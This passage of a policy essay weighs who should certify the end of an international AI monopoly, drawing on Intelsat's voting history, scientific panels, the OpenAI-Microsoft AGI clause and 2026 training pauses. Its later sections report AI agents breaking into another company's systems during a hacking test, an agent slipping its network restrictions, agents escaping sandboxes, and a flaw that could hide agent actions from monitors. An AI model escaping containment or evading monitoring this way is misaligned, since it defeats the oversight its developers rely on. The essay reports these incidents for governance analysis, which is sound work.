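The draft is less clear about what the members would have to do by the deadline. It doesn't set a voting rule for the definitive arrangements or provide for a failure to agree. If the new terms counted as an amendment, the United States could reject them, and the interim terms would presumably continue. Allies that had joined expecting a fairer settlement would then remain in an organisation that one country controlled.

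The original Intelsat kept a similar promise. Its founders signed interim agreements in 1964 that favoured the United States, which agreed to renegotiate them later. Negotiations began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect four years after that. If talks on AI took as long, they would have to start within a year of AGI to meet a five-year deadline.

In 1964, all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The allies could accept poor terms because they expected to be in a stronger position later, while American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Forethought acknowledges that American dominance in AI might grow instead. If so, allies would give up influence early in exchange for later negotiations in which they had even less to offer.

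### From American control to a shared Intelsat

In 1962, Congress prepared the way for Intelsat by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT. COMSAT was a private company, though the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. It invested in Intelsat on behalf of the United States, cast the American votes and managed the entire satellite system.

The interim agreements weighted votes by each country's expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and a limit on later members' votes kept it from falling below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, which required some European support. For a few of these, including budgets and launches, the extra 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5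 points, so with their support the United States could then make these decisions without Europe.

An AI consortium could adopt a threshold that falls over time, so that a small group could delay certification but not prevent it. Intelsat had such a rule, but it weakened only the allies' power to block and left the American veto intact.

The permanent treaty, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), limited any one governor on the organisation's board to 40 per cent of the votes and divided the excess equally among the others. The board could take an important decision with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes they held. With 40 per cent, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but to block a decision completely it needed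 three other governors to withhold their support too.

Intelsat therefore accepted either enough votes or enough governors, whereas Forethought's summary requires both enough votes and enough founders. If the nine AI founders copied Intelsat's option of counting members instead of votes, and set the threshold at all but three founders, six could end the monopoly over American objections. Requiring both majorities protects the largest contributor as well as its allies, but it also lets either side keep the monopoly going.

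Treaty amendments followed the same pattern. The Assembly, in which each state had one vote, first had to approve an amendment. It could then be brought into force either by two thirds of the states, if they held two thirds of the investment, or by 85 per cent of the states, regardless of investment. Once in force, it bound every state that remained a member. The United States accepted for satellites the kind of binding amendment that Reagan rejected for seabed mining in 1982. It could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, which may have made the risk easier to accept.

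COMSAT also lost its position as manager. The treaty gave it a final six-year contract, starting when the treaty entered into force. A Director General was to take charge of all management by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of the contract. The contract required COMSAT to analyse how any proposed rival satellites would affect Intelsat's technical operations, so the board's evidence about competitors came partly from the company that ran the monopoly.

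### The test for rival satellites

In the negotiations over the 1971 treaty, the United States wanted members to promise to use only Intelsat for international public telecommunications, while a group led by France wanted to allow regional systems. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit*, traces the compromise, which became Article XIV(d).

A member that planned a separate international system had to consult the Assembly first. The Assembly examined whether the new satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether they would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". It had six months to give its findings as recommendations. Satellites used solely for national security were exempt.

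The legal force of an unfavourable finding was uncertain. Schwartz describes the compromise as requiring approval by two thirds of the members, but the article itself mentions only recommendations. Intelsat's Director General argued that members might also have a general duty not to defeat the organisation's purpose. Nobody had needed to settle the matter by the time Schwartz wrote, because Intelsat had found that none of the six separate systems it had considered, including a European network, an Arab network and Algeria's use of Soviet satellites, would do significant harm.

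This record may mean the test was lenient, but the early applicants were also unlikely to do much damage. The negotiators had expected regional systems to operate at the edges of the global one rather than compete on its main routes.

A more serious problem with copying the test is that it protected the monopoly's income, so a rival could be safe and useful to customers and still fail. AI consortium members with equity would have a financial reason to judge outside laboratories the same way. Their agreement would have to make danger the only ground for refusal and exclude lost revenue from the assessment.

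### How the United States ended the arrangement

By the 1980s, the United States and its allies had swapped positions on Intelsat. Five companies applied to the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, to run satellites that would compete with Intelsat on routes to Europe and Latin America. Intelsat charged every user the same price for a given type of service, which helped poorer countries, but American officials had come to care more about heavy users, who wanted services it did not provide well.

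In *Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, issued on 28 November 1984, Reagan (1984) declared that separate satellite systems were "required in the national interest". He told the government to consult Intelsat about the systems the regulator authorised. The regulator conditionally approved the first competitors in July 1985, but they could not connect to the public telephone network, so Intelsat kept its main business for the time being.

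The American vote share played little part in this decision. *The New Cable-TV Act*, an article that discusses it, puts COMSAT's share of the board's votes at 24 per cent, which was still the largest but too small to block a two-thirds majority alone. The United States made its choice at home and consulted the other members afterwards.

The United States used access to its market in a similar way to end Intelsat's status as an intergovernmental business. According to a US Senate report on the privatisation bill, the law would deny Intelsat direct access to American customers until it became a private company. The resulting ORBIT Act (*47 USC 763*) set a deadline of 1 April 2001 and required the successor to operate as an independent commercial business. Intelsat transferred its satellites and financial assets to a private company that July, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the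 Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004).

American pressure was one of several causes. Forethought also points to competition, which had forced Intelsat to lower its prices, and to the end of the Cold War, which had removed the United States' political reason for supporting a global system. Fibre-optic cables had taken over much of the telephone traffic. Even so, the American share of the votes had fallen from 60 per cent to about a quarter without a similar loss of power, because Intelsat still needed American customers.

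A large contributor to an AI consortium could do the same. If the United States lost a vote to end exclusivity, it could license its own laboratories and consult the other members later. Under Forethought's draft, enforcing the agreement is a major decision, so the United States could then block any penalty against itself. The founders could prevent this by barring a member from votes on its own violations, but they would still have to penalize the country that hosted half of their computers.

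The other members would also have more to lose than Intelsat's did, since early competition in satellites was likely to cost them only revenue.

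## An independent scientific panel

Equal and weighted votes both leave certification to governments, which may ignore the evidence because they profit from the monopoly or want their own companies to start competing with it. Founders could instead let scientists who hold no equity and represent no state certify the end of the monopoly.

Scientists are also better equipped than diplomats to answer the technical questions. Even if governments kept the final say, a published finding would make it harder for them to claim, against the evidence, that the danger remained or had passed.

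### Who would declare a consensus

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the MIRI researchers cite, makes scientific consensus and public buy-in conditions for lifting a ban. As worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, which does not commit anyone to lifting it afterwards. The statement does not specify who would declare that the conditions have been met.

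Public buy-in is the easier of the two to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo. Pollsters could later ask whether people wanted the ban lifted.

Polling scientists is harder, because someone must first decide whose opinion counts. The people who build frontier systems know them best, but under a monopoly they would work for the consortium or hope to compete with it. Many alignment researchers chose their field because they already thought AI was dangerous. A survey of everyone in machine learning would mostly reach people who had never studied the question.

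Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they believe in and which remedies look promising. For now, the survey would probably produce contradictory answers and no clear majority, although Finke thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent. A standing panel would avoid having to decide whom to survey, since "consensus" would mean whatever its members could agree on, but governments would argue about who sat on it.

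The statement also addresses a different question from the one a consortium faces, namely whether anyone, including an international project, can build superintelligence safely. Scientists might agree that the consortium could do so and still disagree about whether other laboratories could.

### What to ask the panel

Finke examines an arrangement in which states appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax their agreement only when the council approves. In its broadest form, the council would estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe such as human extinction over, for example, the next 25 years, both with the restrictions and without them. The restrictions would end once they no longer made much difference. (Finke's text has the test the other way round, ending the agreement if it substantially lowers the risk, which looks like a slip.)

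States might not accept such a forecast because it covers every danger, and they might weigh the harms differently from the panel. A panel could treat mass unemployment as minor compared with losing control of AI, while a government with a fragile labour market might think it reason enough to wait. States might also agree with the panel about the harms but be more or less cautious. In either case, they would see a binding panel as a limit on their sovereignty, which Finke expects would make them less willing to join.

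This objection matters more if nobody can physically stop a member from resuming development. Finke assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, so a government that strongly disagreed with the panel might break the agreement. Finke therefore ranks preserving sovereignty second among four qualities of a good relaxation condition, behind accuracy but ahead of verifiability and precedent.

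States could keep more control by asking a narrower question. They would choose the technical problems that they thought essential to safety, and the panel would judge only whether researchers had solved them. Finke compares this to the Millennium Prize Problems, a published list of unsolved problems in mathematics, and describes three kinds of achievement that a condition might require:

- a mathematical proof that a capable system meets stated safety requirements, based on the algorithm that researchers extract from its neural network;
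- a capable system that produces no harmful output when well-paid testers try to provoke it;
- a capable system whose outputs researchers can fully explain through a complete list of the concepts it uses.

Many developers regard the proof as unattainable. The second option, testing, is more practical, but it has missed weaknesses in the past. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output on ten test cases. They often succeeded on individual cases, but no tester succeeded on all ten. When the challenge was opened to everyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A panel told to certify any system that no tester had defeated on every case would have approved this one after the first round.

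A narrower question also makes it easier to satisfy the wording without removing the danger. Companies that would profit from ending the monopoly would try to meet the condition whatever its purpose, and opponents would spend money to keep it unmet. Finke accepts that a condition anyone can verify will usually be a less accurate guide to the risk, and does not think any of the three achievements is enough on its own.

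States could combine several narrow tests with a duty on the panel to report any serious danger that the tests miss. That would recover some accuracy, but it would also return to the panel some of the discretion that made states uneasy. Finke recommends that a new organisation draft the conditions and that states then agree to them.

### How much evidence is enough

Even on a narrow technical question, the panel must decide when it has enough evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision always involves a value judgment. Evidence does not make a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his example, people should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than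 that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

A simple calculation applies the argument to an AI monopoly. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that opening would be safe. Let *E* be the harm from early opening and *L* the harm from late opening. Opening has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *E*, and staying closed has an expected harm of *p* × *L*. Opening is therefore the less harmful choice when

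*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

If early opening is nine times as bad as late opening, the panel needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that opening is safe, and if it is 999 times as bad, more than 99.9 per cent sure. Being 95 per cent sure would therefore justify opening in the first case and waiting in the second. If the panel announced only that the evidence was "sufficient", readers would not know which ratio it had assumed.

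States can answer that they will choose the threshold themselves and write it into the agreement. The panel would then estimate *p* and compare it with the agreed figure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave Rudner a similar reply in 1956, arguing that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave the decision to others. As with the voting rule, states could settle the threshold before they knew which outcome it would favour.

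The reply does not remove value judgements altogether. Rudner had already pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability must first accept that the figure is right. Heather Douglas took the argument further in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of excessive regulation, while counting them as healthy raises the risk of harm to people.

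People who test AI systems have to classify doubtful cases too. Suppose a model begins to copy itself to an outside server and then stops. If the testers record this as safe behaviour, the estimated risk falls before anyone has compared it with the threshold. An agreement could require the panel to publish its estimate twice, once with the doubtful cases counted as failures and once without. The classification would matter only if the two figures fell on opposite sides of the threshold, and governments would then at least know that the result depended on how cautiously the doubtful cases were classified.

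The founders would also have to choose a threshold that evidence could meet. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a frequency from, so an estimate of 99.9 per cent would rely heavily on opinion. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said in an interview in allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A demand for near-certainty could keep the monopoly in place indefinitely.

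### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have already agreed to let experts decide when certain exclusive rights would end. Under the partnership they formed in 2019, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI has an AGI problem* (Field, 2025) points out that OpenAI had a reason to announce AGI early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had a reason to slow the process down.

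OpenAI and Microsoft also needed a definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites press reports of an undisclosed agreement from 2023 that counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition involves Finke's trade-off between verifiability and accuracy. Profit is easier to check than general intelligence, but a company may earn $100 billion from a system that is far from AGI.

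On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement gave the panel no power to consider the question unless OpenAI first made a declaration. The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Subject | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
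|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Lasts through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Lasts through 2032, not exclusive |
| Access to OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI or after 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | End when the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 whatever the technical progress, up to a cap |

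The October announcement did not explain who would appoint the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the two companies would appoint it and had not disclosed the members or the criteria. OpenAI declined to give Field any details. Two parties with opposite interests might have appointed a balanced panel, as can happen in commercial arbitration, but it would not have represented anyone else affected by the finding.

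Microsoft and OpenAI stated in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later they published amended terms, which do not mention the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead because payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. His conclusion is well founded for payments and exclusivity, but the public terms leave open whether the panel still affects Microsoft's access to research methods. None of the passages Willison collects names a member of the panel or reports a decision by it.

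Six months after agreeing to rely on experts, the companies had largely replaced the experts' finding with fixed dates. OpenAI said the amendment was partly meant to provide predictability. States in an AI consortium might want the same once companies had to plan investments around an uncertain verdict. A fixed date does little harm when it governs royalties, but one governing frontier AI would allow development to resume whether or not anyone had made it safe.

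### The United Nations panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing body to a global panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it on 26 August 2025, without a vote. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and publish one main report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military AI.

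The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the United Nations. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest and keep the disclosure up to date once appointed. Such a conflict does not automatically exclude anyone. According to Minkara, of the United Nations information centre in Washington, the members come from companies and governments as well as from universities, civil society and international organisations.

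No country had forced a vote on the panel's mandate, but its membership was contentious. The Inquirer reports that Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews (2026). The American delegate complained that the selection was not transparent and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

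The panel can only describe the evidence, so no country has to cede authority over AI to it. If the United States objects to such a panel, it would presumably object more strongly to one that could decide whether a monopoly ends. The United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, might still accept a binding panel if it had more influence over appointments, but other members would then have less reason to trust the panel's decisions.

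The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also says that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The next annual report is due to inform a meeting of governments in May 2027.

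Exclusivity would ease that difficulty, because the ban would hold while scientists gathered evidence. But the ban would also prevent the panel from observing how outside laboratories behave when they train frontier systems, which is what it would need to know. The consortium might have to license one outside laboratory under close supervision and let the panel study the results.

A certifying panel would also need powers and safeguards that the United Nations panel lacks. The existing panel synthesises published research and does not test systems. A certifying panel would need access to the consortium's models, failed experiments and staff to judge its secret research. It would also have to consider military uses, since an outside laboratory's model could help an army or a terrorist group. Disclosure rules do not protect panel members from pressure by governments and employers, so they would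 need other safeguards.

### When the experts disagree

Reports on AI risk usually deal with disagreement by describing it. The British government published the rules for what became the International AI Safety Report in *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024). The rules require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree and to present the debate objectively. The writers should work towards consensus, but the report can record dissenting views if differences persist.

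The 2024 interim report followed this approach. According to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, experts disagreed about both what AI could already do and how it would develop, and the interim report set out differing opinions on the likelihood of extreme risks such as AI-enabled terrorism. The United Nations panel has a looser formula, under which its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point.

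Before the United Nations panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an expert committee draft the annual report and an advisory council review it to give it political legitimacy. The council could add dissenting footnotes, change the wording by a two-thirds majority, and approve the whole report by the same majority if it could not reach consensus. The General Assembly did not include such a council in the panel's terms. Footnotes would do little harm to a certification, because readers could see who disagreed and why. The power to change the wording is more dangerous, because a council that wanted the monopoly to continue could change "the methods work" to "the methods show promise".

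A report can leave a disagreement unresolved, but a certifying panel must give an answer. Suppose a panel has twelve members and the agreement allows the monopoly to end if the estimated risk of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. Ten members put the risk at 0.1 per cent and two put it at 20 per cent. The panel would certify if it used the median estimate, which is 0.1 per cent, but refuse if it used the average, which is about 3.4 per cent. Both methods are defensible, since the median prevents one or two members with extreme estimates from controlling the result, while the average gives weight to a minority that may have seen a danger the others missed.

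The founders would therefore have to choose the method of combining estimates when they chose the threshold. If they left the method to the panel, its members would be choosing whether to end the monopoly or wait, while appearing to make only a statistical decision. The founders should also require members to publish their individual estimates and reasons. If the two pessimists in the example were the only specialists in how AI systems escape control, governments would have good reason to hesitate over the certificate, even though ten of the twelve experts had supported it.

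## The consortium's own leadership

A scientific panel would depend on the consortium's managers and engineers for much of what it learned about frontier AI. The founders could instead let the consortium's director and senior managers certify the end of the monopoly. They would then decide when other developers could start competing with them.

### What insiders know

People who work with a system every day notice problems that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July in which some staff, using a model trained for long tasks, met new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI then paused access to the model. A panel that relied on the same tests would have missed the failures too.

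Insiders can also act within days, whereas the United Nations' scientific panel publishes one main report a year. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

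The consortium's leaders would also know how much computing power their safety methods need. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A method that needs this much might work at a wealthy consortium and fail at a laboratory that devoted less to it. The leaders could warn a certifying body about this before it assumed that others would copy the method.

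Speed matters less for certification than for a pause. A day's delay can be disastrous when a system is escaping control, but another three months adds little to a monopoly that has lasted for years. The leaders' ability to act quickly is therefore a good reason to let them halt their own work but a weak reason to let them end the ban. Their experience also comes from one organisation, so they may know little about how a laboratory with different staff and investors would behave.

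### Reasons to delay and reasons to hasten

The consortium's leaders would lose a good deal if the monopoly ended. Governments might cut the consortium's budget once they could buy frontier AI elsewhere. Its director could be less sure that heads of government would return a call if the consortium were one of several frontier laboratories instead of the only one. Ending the monopoly might also force the consortium to share secret research, including its mistakes.

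A director might also delay certification out of conviction. The AI company Anthropic has justified its work by arguing that safety-focused laboratories should lead the field rather than "cede that ground to developers less focused on safety", as Lawfare quotes it. A consortium director who believed this would regard refusing to certify as a duty. The belief might be correct, but it would make it hard for the director to judge the evidence about other developers fairly.

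Other motives would push the leaders to end the monopoly early. Companies planning to enter frontier AI would offer them jobs. Governments that had expected new medicines might blame them for slow progress. Some leaders would want to escape the inspectors and member states that supervised them. Leaders who held equity would gain from delay if its value came from monopoly profits, but from an early end if they could sell their shares only once the consortium became an ordinary company.

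The staff would have different interests from the leaders, who would enjoy most of the status. Under a monopoly, an engineer has only one possible employer. Ending it would bring competing offers, especially if that also ended contracts like those in MAGIC that bar former staff from similar projects. A safety researcher might fear that a consortium with competitors would spend less on safety. Staff would also see many failures before the director did, but would have to report them to someone who might not want to hear about them.

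### A simple payoff comparison

A small calculation shows how these motives could affect a director's decision. Let *B* be the director's personal benefit from each year of exclusivity, including salary, status and control. Let *G* be the personal gain at opening, *T* the years left in office and *r* the rate at which the director discounts future benefits. Suppose the director must decide now, and that the next review will come only after the director has left. The value today of keeping the monopoly is then

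*V* = *B* × [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*T*)] / *r*,

and a purely selfish director keeps it if *V* is greater than *G*.

The table uses invented numbers: a benefit of $1 million at the end of each year, a gain of $4 million at opening and a discount rate of 10 per cent.

| Years left in office | Value of keeping the monopoly | Value of opening now | Selfish choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | $1.74 million | $4 million | Open |
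| 8 | $5.33 million | $4 million | Keep |

The choice changes at about 5.4 years. Both directors have the same evidence about AI, and neither result depends on it.

A more realistic director would also suffer if an early opening ended in disaster. Suppose that the loss of reputation, the legal liability and the guilt would together be as bad as losing $20 million. The director with two years left would then open as long as the chance of disaster was below about 11 per cent. The director with eight years left would keep the monopoly even if that chance were zero. By the earlier calculation, states that considered early opening 999 times as bad as late opening would want the chance below 0.1 per cent before opening, so they would find the first director far too bold and the second too cautious.

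The assumption of a single review matters. If the directors could open whenever they liked and still collect the $4 million, both would wait until just before leaving office, because another year in charge would be worth more to them than receiving it a year sooner. Shorter terms would shorten the delay, but the date of opening would still depend on the director's contract.

Nobody can measure these benefits precisely, and many people would put the public's safety ahead of them. The calculation is mainly useful for checking the rules by identifying directors who would need unusual integrity to decide well.

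### What AI companies did in 2026

Several times in 2026, company leaders had to make a related decision about whether their own work was safe enough to continue. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays".

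OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later, after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Neither post specifies how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether the company had met its own standard.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking under OpenAI's own rules, and that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The evidence was substantial. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking, up from 59 per cent.

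OpenAI wrote the standard, designed many of the tests and itself decided that the remaining 8.5 per cent was acceptable given the other safeguards. It also had a commercial interest, because it regarded sales of AI for defence against hackers as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). However, it initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so revenue was not its only concern.

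The September pause revealed a mistake in OpenAI's safety reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes how an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the agent could not reach the live Internet and that its monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. An alert did reach a human reviewer, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert as false within 30 minutes. This alert may not have had top priority, but the response was slower than people assume when they favor insiders for their speed.

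OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume training the one that had escaped its restrictions. It promised to restart the others "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

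Outsiders may see dangers that insiders miss, as well as the reverse. During the pause, OpenAI's own test agents broke out of their restricted environments and reached the Internet, and the company repaired the flaws they had used. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, two outside evaluators had disclosed further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

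Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objects to how the company handled the July attack. It points out that employees decided how quickly to resume work on the same models after only partial repairs, although the non-profit that controls OpenAI on safety matters is ultimately responsible for such decisions. A consortium could have the same problem if its member states held formal authority but learned of a restart only afterwards.

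#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and will make up for part of the lost time.

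Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic's investors. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that the company's shares, which had begun trading two weeks earlier, rose by more than 10 per cent that day. They were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution.

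Anthropic also set itself a rule to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Anthropic describes its rule as experimental and may extend it. Still, Amodei's support for a longer wait that would also bind rivals suggests that competition weakens self-restraint.

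In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes does not. Outsiders can't easily test the promise to stop because it depends on what the company's leaders believe.

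#### Why a monopolist's position differs

These pauses were costly and voluntary, which suggests that leaders sometimes act against their commercial interests. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to continue. They may have been short because every week of waiting helped a competitor, or because the repairs took only a few weeks. Without published conditions for restarting, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

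Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. No company could wait that long alone. A worldwide consortium could, because it would have no rival to lose its lead to. That is one of the best arguments for a monopoly, but the consortium would also face little outside pressure to admit that it had waited long enough.

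The two decisions also affect different companies. In August, OpenAI's leaders decided whether OpenAI could train, whereas a consortium's leaders would decide whether everyone else could, as if OpenAI's leaders chose when Anthropic could start its next model. The commercial interest that tempts a company to shorten its own pause would also tempt it to lengthen a rival's. The events of 2026 therefore support letting the consortium's leaders halt its own work, but not letting them certify the end of the monopoly.

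### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

OpenAI proposed capability thresholds on 30 November 2026 and wants the first demonstration of safeguards to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a concrete goal, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would be based partly on perplexity, for which lower scores mean better prediction. OpenAI's models began producing major mathematical results at a score of about 0.76 on a logarithmic scale, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between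 0.68 and 0.70. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture the large gains from training models to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's own graph, although they were released almost three years apart. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of the progress between them. Laboratories also use different test data, which makes their scores difficult to compare.

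The proposal names no judge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that it also leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would have. Citing TechCrunch, InfoCom adds that the published scores come from OpenAI's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. If each developer measured its own models and approved its own safeguards, the scheme would formalise the self-judgement that OpenAI practised in August and September. In a separate policy post, OpenAI asks governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. Governments would then set the standards, but someone would still have to decide whether a developer had met them.

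If a consortium's leaders used such thresholds to decide which outside laboratories to admit, they could reject a competitor by calling its safeguards insufficient. COMSAT had a similar conflict of interest at Intelsat.

### Limiting the leadership's role

The simplest remedy is to let the leadership propose ending the monopoly but leave the decision to others. The leaders would submit their evidence and answer questions, and could warn of a danger at any time. They should not be the only ones able to propose this, because they could then keep the monopoly by saying nothing. The panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on had this flaw, since it could not consider whether AGI existed until OpenAI had declared it. Member states could avoid the problem by setting review dates in advance or letting a minority of members request a review.

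Founders could also make pay independent of the date of opening. They would have to address both the director's gain at opening and the income from each further year of monopoly. If they only reduced the gain at opening from $4 million to $1 million, by forbidding equity and restricting later jobs, both directors in the example would prefer to keep the monopoly, because each further year would still bring $1 million.

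Suppose that $700,000 of that yearly benefit is salary, and the founders guarantee it until the end of the term whether or not the monopoly ends. Only the remaining $300,000 a year, the value of status and control, would depend on the monopoly continuing. The director with two years left would again prefer to open and the one with eight would prefer to wait, but both would have much less at stake. The director with two years left would open only if the chance of disaster were below about 2.4 per cent, compared with 11 per cent before. Better pay rules would reduce the bias but not remove it, and they would not address sincere distrust of rivals.

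Staff who disagree with the director need a way to tell the certifying body. The agreement could require the leadership to attach written dissents to its proposal, and let staff send evidence to the certifying body without permission. Anthropic's proposed rules for AI companies include whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder. Under a scheme such as MAGIC, which threatens prison for disclosing secrets, the law would have to exempt these reports explicitly.

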